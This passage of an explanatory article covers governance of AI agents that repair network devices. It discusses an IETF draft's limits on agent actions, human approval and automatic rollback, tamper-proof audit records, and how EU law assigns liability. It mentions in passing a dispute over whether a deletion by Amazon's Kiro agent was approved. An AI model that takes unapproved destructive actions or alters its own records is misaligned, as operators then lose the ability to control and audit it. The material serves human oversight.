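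In Britain, telecoms companies must inform the regulator, Ofcom, as soon as reasonably practicable of incidents that significantly affect their service. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in July 2024 after an error in a server file disrupted emergency calls for more than ten hours. Ofcom faulted BT's response more than the error. BT's first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poorly documented and the staff did not know the procedure.

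None of these three cases is reported to have involved an AI agent, but they suggest that a regulator would ask the same questions after an agent's mistake, such as whether the change was reviewed and whether staff could reverse it. The penalties were small for companies of this size and alone give them little reason to spend heavily on safeguards.

### Guidance and draft standards

In December 2025 the American agency CISA, Australia's cyber-security centre and several partner agencies published non-binding advice called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The document advises operators to keep people responsible for decisions, to plan for the AI's failure, and not to use language models for safety decisions. It was not written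 for routers, but it applies more directly when a network carries commands to such equipment.

The most detailed proposal for networks is *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026), by two engineers at the network software company Arrcus. It applies to systems that consult an external language model and can change a router without approval for each action. It excludes AI that only advises, automation that follows fixed rules, and systems without direct access to devices.

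The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. It is not a standard. The IETF lists it as an individual draft, meaning no working group has adopted it, and its stated expiry date of 25 September 2026 has passed. Its "must" and "shall" requirements are binding only if an operator writes them into a contract or policy.

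Smith and Palin give the language model no access to the router. The model proposes an action, and ordinary software checks the proposal and carries it out. The main constraints on that software are:

| Subject | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Choice of action | Only actions that both the developer and the operator have listed in advance |
| Size | One interface, neighbour or protocol instance at a time, with no multi-step repairs |
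| Rate | 5 actions an hour by default and 20 at most, with 3 a day on any one target by default |
| Risk | Actions rated "high", such as changing a route's cost, need human approval by default |
| Failure | Automatic reversal and a call to a person if the repair does not help |
| Missing logs or alerts | No repairs until they work again |
| Initial settings | Repairs are off until an operator changes two separate settings |

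The draft forbids some actions even if an operator wants to allow them, including changing routing policy or login controls and running arbitrary commands. The agent also may not edit access lists, so it could find the wrong "deny" in R2's list but would have to ask an engineer to correct it. The draft would let an agent do roughly what Facebook's repair software did in 2018, such as restarting a port, with a language model choosing among the remedies. An agent that writes its own commands, like Azure SRE Agent, could not comply with these limits.

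Under the draft, the agent also stops making changes when several critical routing alarms appear at once, since its edits could disturb routers that are already recovering. This would have kept an agent from adding to the confusion in many of the outages described earlier, but also from helping. Smith and Palin argue that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. That seems right for a slow link, but less certain when emergency calls are failing and no engineer is available.

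A second draft submitted to the IETF covers how to observe, stop and redirect AI agents safely. It describes the problem and sets out areas for later work, so operators cannot yet implement it. Pearce reports that TM Forum has a related aim, to "turn trust into proof" so that an operator can show whether an agent stayed within its limits. That would require a reliable record of what the agent did.

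### What an audit record must hold

An audit record should let an investigator reconstruct a change without asking the agent to explain itself. For the repair of R2's list, it would contain:

| Part of the record | Example | What it lets an investigator find out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The branch's complaint, and the configurations and telemetry the agent read, with times | Whether the agent had wrong or outdated information |
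| Model and settings | The exact model version, its instructions, tools and permissions | Whether an update or a new permission changed its behaviour |
| Proposed edit | Line 10 changed from "deny" to "permit" | Whether the agent asked for what R2 received |
| Checks | The requirements tested, the version of the verifier and each result | Whether a check missed the fault or never ran |
| Approver | The engineer's name, the time and what the request showed, or the rule that allowed the change without approval | Whether review failed or nobody reviewed the change |
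| Result | The commands R2 accepted, its configuration before and after, later tests and any rollback | Whether the repair worked and what it broke |

The draft by Smith and Palin requires records that include the full prompt and response, the state of the router before and after the action, and the outcome. Its minimum list omits the model version. It requires recording whether a person approved the action, but not who did. Both gaps could matter in a dispute like the one over Amazon's Kiro agent, where it is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion.

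Rerunning the agent cannot replace a stored record, because a second run might produce a different edit and the supplier may have withdrawn the old model. Even a complete record may not show why the model proposed an edit, since the reasons it writes down may not be what led to the edit. But the record can show what information the model received and what it proposed, which is usually enough to find the safeguard that failed.

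The agent must not be able to alter the record, and an operator should store it outside the network under repair. The record also needs protection from outsiders, since the prompts in it may contain configurations and maps of the network. Smith and Palin suggest keeping records for at least 365 days, about twice the AI Act's minimum. The longer period is safer for network changes because a fault can stay hidden for months until another change or an unusual load exposes it.

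### Who is responsible for the harm

Regulators usually turn first to the company that provides the service. AT&T paid the penalty for the 2023 outage even though a contractor's technician had caused it, and an operator is unlikely to be treated more leniently if a supplier's AI agent makes the mistake. Whether the operator can recover its losses from the supplier depends mostly on their contract.

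EU law shapes some of those contracts. Where appropriate, companies covered by the NIS2 regulation must require their suppliers to report incidents promptly and to allow audits or provide audit reports. For high-risk AI, EU law also requires a written agreement between the supplier of the finished system and the companies that provide its parts, including the language model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the system's supplier needs to comply with the law. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

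An operator that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job may also take over the supplier's legal duties. The supplier must then hand over documentation and disclose known weaknesses, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore avoid much of this work by adding a sentence to its terms. If repair agents are not high-risk, none of these duties applies, and a small operator may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

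The EU's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They let individuals harmed by an outage claim for injury, damage to private property or lost personal data without proving that the maker was careless. They do not cover a company's lost sales, which are likely to be the largest cost of many network failures. The European Commission also proposed a law to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but dropped it in 2025.

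Courts would still have to decide what counts as a defect in an agent. A wrong edit might come from the model, the supplier's instructions to it, an outdated network map or permissions that the operator set too broadly. Such questions can be hard to settle even when no AI is reportedly involved, as in the argument over the November 2026 air traffic failure.
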